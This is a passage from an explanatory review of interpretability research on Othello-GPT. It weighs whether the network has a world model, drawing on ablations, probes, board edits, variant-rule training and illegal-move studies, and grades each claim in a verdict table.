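The researchers then switched off the neurons that the trees had identified as detecting one particular pattern. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do help the network recognise moves made legal by that pattern. Other parts of the network must also contribute, because the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds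 of the cases where that pattern made it legal. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate from earlier work, a set of circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow local rules.

### Is a board built from local rules a world model?

Some people take findings like these to show that Othello-GPT has no world model. They argue that a world model of Othello would be a compact procedure that works the same way everywhere on the board, whereas the network has many separate rules, some of them unreliable.

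Commenters on the post by Lin and colleagues replied that any network of this kind would look like a collection of local rules. The obvious way to follow a game is to update the board after each move, but that can take 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers. It has to work on many parts of the board at once, using incomplete information about earlier positions. Even an ordinary program that loops over the board looking for legal moves carries out a long series of local checks. If it ran them all at the same time, an observer without the source code might see only a mass of unrelated rules.

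This reply is right that having many parts doesn't disqualify a system from having a world model. But on its own, it would also apply to a lookup table, which has many parts too. We need to know whether the parts work through a common representation of the board, and whether a short description could generate all the rules.

The edits are good evidence of a common representation. One disc can help make several moves legal, in different directions. If each pattern neuron had its own record of the discs, changing one record would have corrected some moves and left others wrong. Instead, a single change to the hidden state made the set of moves the network treated as legal match the new board almost completely. The neurons that Singh and colleagues described also fit this account, since the trees predict their activity largely from what is on the squares.

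The half of the computation that finds legal moves has a short description. Its 1,036 patterns are the rule for a legal move, written out for every square, direction and distance, so a network that detects them all applies that rule exactly. The rules that compute who owns each disc are less tidy, as the one for A4 shows.

One way to test these rules is to use the board's symmetry. The starting position looks the same after half a turn of the board, which moves A4 to H5, B4 to G5 and C4 to F5. If the network has the same rule for H5, G5 and F5 as for A4, B4 and C4, and its other rules match in similar ways, then one general rule may describe many of them. If the rules differ arbitrarily from place to place, the network has learned something closer to a list of exceptions.

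The objection therefore fails against the claim stated at the start, that the network represents the board and uses that representation. That claim leaves open how the network computes the board. The objection has more force against stronger claims, such as the claim that the network can follow *every* legal game, because rules that are only usually right will sometimes combine to give a wrong board.

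### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues, whose tests exposed the taxi networks, also applied them to both versions of Othello-GPT. The first two rows of this table repeat results from Li and colleagues for comparison:

| | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice is illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Two-layer probe misreads a square | 1.7% | 9.4% |
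| Compression | 98% | 0% |
| Distinction recall | 100% | 27% |
| Legal games with 1% random detours | 99% | 66% |
| Legal games with 10% random detours | 97% | 5% |

The network trained on random games treated different histories almost identically when they led to the same board, which would be difficult to reproduce with memorised games or a tally. But the researchers tested only boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. Random games seldom reach the same board after the first several moves, so most of the test boards were probably from openings, and the detours are better evidence about the rest of the game.

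Memorised games and local rules remain serious alternatives to a world model as explanations of the championship network's play. Its compression score of zero may understate what it learned, since the test boards came from random play, which it had never seen, and it has learned to give bad moves a low probability even when they are legal. Its poor results on the detour test are harder to explain this way, because that test required only that it keep making legal moves. A probe could still read most of the board from the network, so it may have a partial model that works in positions from ordinary play.

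Strategic play could explain the difference, as with the taxi network trained on shortest paths, but so could the number of games, since the championship network had less than a hundredth as many to learn from. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained the same type of network from scratch on random games. With 200,000 games, 13.6% of its choices were illegal, and with two million, 10.4% still were. Random games therefore do not produce a reliable network unless there are a great many of them. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare networks trained on equal numbers of random and championship games.

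Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every one chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, so the result doesn't depend on one network design. Earlier training on ordinary text did not generally help and often made the networks worse.

They also found that a linear transformation could bring the hidden states of different networks into close agreement, and they consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. The agreement suggests that the networks learned something in common. But networks trained on the same games might also learn the same tally or shortcuts, so it does little to distinguish between the explanations.

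When the networks had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of attempts failed. Two independent moves, each with an error rate below 0.1%, should fail less than 0.2% of the time. Accuracy on the next move is therefore a poor guide to accuracy over even two moves.

### Changing the rules

A network trained on one game always meets the same rules, so it is hard to tell what it has learned about the board from what it has learned about the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, separated the two by training networks on pairs of games. Each pair could include ordinary Othello and these variants:

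- In *NoMidFlip*, a move captures only the two outermost discs in a trapped line.
- In *DelFlank*, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs.
- In *Iago*, the rules are those of Othello, but the words for the squares are shuffled.

The networks learned both games in each pair almost perfectly, but they did not keep a separate board for each. Editing the board in one game worked nearly as well with a probe trained on the other game's positions as with a probe trained on the game being edited.

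The Iago result is especially informative because the two games share no links between words and squares. The probes for the two games initially had an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After the researchers rotated one set of probes to fit the other, the similarity was 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to bring even shuffled probes to 0.68.

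In a more demanding test, Chawla and colleagues calculated a single rotation from the hidden states in one set of games and applied it to the hidden states in new ones. After the rotation, a network that had read a game of ordinary Othello predicted the corresponding moves in Iago almost perfectly. The rotation worked at every layer except the last. The network's representation of the game therefore does not depend on particular words, which is further evidence that the network did not simply memorise lists of moves.

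NoMidFlip has the same rule for legal moves as Othello and differs only in which discs a move captures. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. To predict well, a network has to represent which game a sequence probably comes from and apply that game's capture rule. The researchers found activity in the middle layers that encodes which game is more likely. Changing this activity switched the rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening, while a matched control change did not.

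These results show that the network can update one kind of board representation according to different rules. They do not show how it does so, and it could have a collection of local rules for each game.

### Illegal moves late in the game

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used the original Othello-GPT to generate 1,000 games, sampling each move from the network's probabilities. Every move was legal in 885 of the games.

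They also report that the probability of an illegal move rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. According to the appendix, this is the chance accumulated over the whole game up to that point, averaged over games that had stayed legal, although the main text presents it as the chance of an illegal choice at that move. If 11.5% of games include an illegal move within 58 moves, the average chance is about 0.2% per move. This is higher than Li and colleagues' 0.01% because they counted only the network's top choice, whereas random selection sometimes picks a move with a low probability.

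Cao and colleagues then replaced single moves in real games with illegal ones and read the hidden state at the replaced move. Given one legal and one illegal move, a linear probe identified the illegal one 94% of the time. It also detected, less reliably, whether the move was on an occupied square, captured nothing or would have been legal only for the other player. A simpler detector, which needed no examples of illegal moves, measured how much the hidden state changed from one turn to the next. It identified the illegal move about 68% of the time, or 75% when the researchers first split the hidden state into a larger set of features.

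This shows that the hidden state contains information about broken rules, but not that the network represents the rules themselves. The network had already computed which moves were legal before it read the illegal one, so the probe may be detecting that the network gave that move a low probability. A network using local rules would produce the same signal. The researchers leave the question of cause and effect to future work.

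Another of their comparisons is better evidence about whether the network tracks changes to the board. They took 1,000 positions and continued each with two alternative legal moves, one that captured a particular disc and one that did not. The board probe's readings of that disc after the two moves differed by an average of 14 in log-odds, which is a factor of about a million in the odds. A tally of moves that ignored captures would have given nearly the same reading after both.

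### The verdict by strength of claim

The evidence supports different verdicts for the network trained on random games, depending on what the claim asserts:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The hidden state encodes the board | Established, with less accuracy late in the game |
| The network uses this board to choose legal moves | Established, but other mechanisms also contribute |
| The network represents how moves change the board | Partly supported |
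| The network follows the rules in all legal games | False |

The encoded board meets the "learned" condition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg only because it includes the discs' colours, since a weighted sum of the moves is enough to determine which squares are empty. The board also meets their "emergent" condition, since many different boards allow the same set of legal moves.

The second verdict depends mainly on the edits. They show only a partial causal world model, since the network also seems to have shortcuts that let it find legal moves before it has computed the state of the whole board.

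The third claim is harder to judge because the network has information about change. Nanda and colleagues could read from the network's hidden state which discs the last move had captured. When they subtracted the direction for "captured" at one of those discs, the network's moves largely fitted a board on which the capture had not happened. These findings, together with the variants in *MetaOthello*, make it very likely that the network computes captures and uses the results. But a transition model should also give the next board for *any* board and move, and the network may be able to do this only for boards it has worked out from a list of moves.

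An experimenter could test this by editing one disc and then adding a move that captures different discs on the edited board than on the real one. If the network's new board follows from the edited one, the network has a rule for getting from one board to the next. If the edited disc reverts to its real colour, the network is probably computing each board from scratch using the moves.

The fourth claim is false because the network's top choice is occasionally illegal. A weaker version is true, since the network is right in nearly all positions from random play and recovers well from detours. Vafa and colleagues also tried detours in which they replaced the network's choice with the legal move it assigned the lowest probability, and at least 96% of the games were still legal. That is a mild test compared with the strongest adversary that Balogh and Jelasity used on chess networks. Running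 that adversary against Othello-GPT could show whether its rare mistakes are isolated or whether an opponent can reach them from almost any opening.
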